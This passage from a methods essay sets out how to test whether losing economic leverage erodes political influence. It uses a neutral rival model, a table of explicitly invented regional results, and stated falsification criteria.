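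The fourth step has two parts because an oil state no longer needs taxes, while the government of a country with a declining region still wants whatever taxes people there can pay. If the model predicts outcomes well for other oil states but poorly for declining regions, the link may be specific to taxation, and the modeler shouldn't extend it to lost jobs.

The rival model in the fifth step follows Shalizi and Thomas, who recommend the "neutral models" that biologists use. A neutral model of evolution includes mutation and chance but no natural selection, so researchers can see how much of a pattern appears without selection. The rival here should likewise include everything except spread between institutions. A rival made by randomizing dates, as in the Arab Spring test, is too easy to beat.

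The next table shows invented results for four regions. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the share of contested decisions that went the way most residents wanted.

| Region | Actual change | Predicted with coupling | Predicted without coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | −12 | −10 | −4 |
| East | −3 | −8 | −4 |
| South | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| West | +2 | −6 | −3 |
| Average error | | 3.75 | 4.5 |

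The model with coupling has the smaller average error, but it is closer in only two of the four regions, so the result is roughly a draw. Its prediction is far off in the West, where people gained influence after losing their jobs. If resistance explains that, the map in the first step should have included a strong enough negative link. Adding one afterward would improve the fit, but the modeler would then need to test the revised model on new regions.

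### What would count against coupling

The modeler has to decide beforehand how weak a link would have to be before it stopped mattering. Suppose the published limit for the link from the economy to the state is 0.2. The hypothesis would fail for this link if two things happened together:

- In places where people lost leverage over the economy for outside reasons, the whole range of plausible estimates for the link lay below 0.2 within the stated delay.
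- The model without coupling predicted the held-out cases at least as well.

The range matters more than the best estimate. An estimate of 0.05 with a range from −0.05 to 0.15 would count against the link, but the same estimate with a range from −0.4 to 0.5 would leave the question open. With so few independent cases, the wider range is more likely.

A defender of the model might reply that the losses were too small to reach a tipping point. The models allow this, because a link can seem harmless until the pressure is high enough. The sample therefore has to include severe losses, such as towns where the only large employer closed, and a defender who expects a threshold has to state it in the first step. If people in towns well beyond that threshold kept their political influence for longer than the stated delay, the reply would fail.

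A range entirely below zero would be the strongest result against the hypothesis for this link. It would mean that people who lost leverage over their employers gained influence over the state, as we would expect from Jedlička's account of resistance.
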